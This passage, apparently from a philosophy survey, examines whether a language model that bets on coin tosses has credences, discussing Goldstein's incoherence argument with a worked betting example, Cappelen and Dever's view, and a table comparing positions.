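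The account does help explain why incoherence need not count against a system having credences. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, to which the standards of rationality don't apply, from a person who fails to meet them. The standards apply to anything that aims at the truth, because incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has credences of 0.8 in heads and 0.4 in tails. Changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers its total squared error from 0.20 to 0.18 if the coin lands heads, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it lands tails. The model still has credences, even though this change would make them more accurate.

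### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues that the outputs of language models are bound to be incoherent because of how the models select words. In the table, which adapts one of Goldstein's examples, a spinner can stop on red, blue or green, and a model gives some probability to each of three answers about the odds.

| Answer | Probability the model gives it | Red | Blue | Red or blue |
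|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always outputs its most probable answer will output 30% when asked about red and 40% when asked about blue. When asked about "red or blue", it will output 30%, because two of the answers give 30% and have a combined probability of 0.6.

If it bets at these odds, it will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 on red and $40 for one worth $100 on blue, and sell a ticket worth $100 on "red or blue" for $30. It must pay out on the third ticket whatever it wins on the first two, so it loses $40 wherever the spinner stops. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three answers, which gives coherent probabilities of 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein shows that a model's preferences can be incoherent in the same way, so that it chooses A over B, B over C, and C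 over A. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities makes the problem worse.

The argument assumes that the model spreads its probability over several answers. Goldstein expects this because training text contains varied opinions and training discourages extreme predictions. But a network could calculate the average first and then give nearly all its probability to "21%", as it does with "4" after "2 + 2 =". Goldstein concedes that such a model may be conceivable, and language models that reason in writing already do something like this when a problem has a definite answer. The betting model's problem has a definite answer, so the argument is weakest there.

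It is stronger for forecasts of real events, where there is no agreed calculation. Goldstein also expects models to be more coherent within a conversation than across several, as Filbry and colleagues found. So even if the underlying model is too incoherent to have beliefs, each conversation might produce an agent that has them.

People are incoherent too, as Allais's and Ellsberg's problems show. Goldstein accepts that this doesn't rule out beliefs in people, whose lapses we can attribute to noise or a particular bias interfering with their beliefs and desires. But Goldstein thinks a better explanation for a language model is that it outputs whatever its token probabilities favour.

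This comparison seems unfair to the language model, because token probabilities explain an output in roughly the way that nerve signals explain a person's bet. We would still want to know why the model gave "buy" a high probability, and the best answer might mention how likely it considers heads.

A further objection applies even if a model's inner states are coherent. Goldstein denies that they have the role of beliefs, because beliefs produce actions by combining with desires, whereas a language model picks words by their probability. But Goldstein grants that a network could weigh outcomes by their value in its middle layers and then give the best action a high probability. If the betting model switched to tails as soon as someone swapped the prizes, that would be some evidence that it weighs outcomes in this way.

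### Starting from ordinary observations

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the debate should start instead from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it answers "Paris". They add that some mental features imply others. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. We recognise minds in other people without examining their neurons, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to hold language models to a stricter standard.

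They also criticise two common arguments against this view. One goes from "it predicts the next word" to "it *only* predicts the next word", which is like concluding that Michael Jordan is only a basketball player. The other treats poor performance as evidence that there is no mind, but small children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. The comparison with children is a good reply to anyone who points to a few silly answers about coins, but it is less effective against Goldstein, whose argument concerns the structure of a model's choices rather than the number of its mistakes.

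Hofweber and colleagues consider a similar argument from knowledge to belief and find it too simple. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a dictionary doesn't understand questions. But then their argument would depend on the claim that the betting model understands questions about the coin, which a sceptic denies.

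Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the betting model believes that heads has a 79% chance. As the first section explained, this is different from having a credence of 0.79 in heads. We can't use the Principal Principle to infer the credence from the belief, because the principle applies only to agents that already have credences.

### What each view implies for the betting model

None of these views requires Bayesian computation. For interpretivists, the model's updating is one more piece of behaviour that its credences should make sense of, and any reasonable method of updating would do. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the norm of Bayesian updating applies to current language models at all, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. (The tosses in the betting model's prompt look like a reasonable candidate.)

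| View | Does the betting model have a credence in heads? | What would help to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism | Possibly, but simpler rules also explain its bets | Varied choices that one set of credences and desires predicts |
| Representationalism, following Goldstein and Levinstein | It probably represents the coin's bias, but this may not amount to belief | Evidence that the same state guides its actions under different prompts |
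| Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions | It probably meets accuracy, and the other three are untested | Probes on other subjects, and changes to the inner estimate |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Yes, if its training gave its states the aim of truth | Its training history |
| Goldstein | Doubtful for the underlying model, possible for the agent in one conversation | Whether its bets stay coherent across separate conversations |
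| Cappelen and Dever | It has beliefs about the coin, if it understands the questions | An argument from those beliefs to degrees of belief |
| "Belief" as a modelling term | Yes, because it reports a probability | Nothing further |
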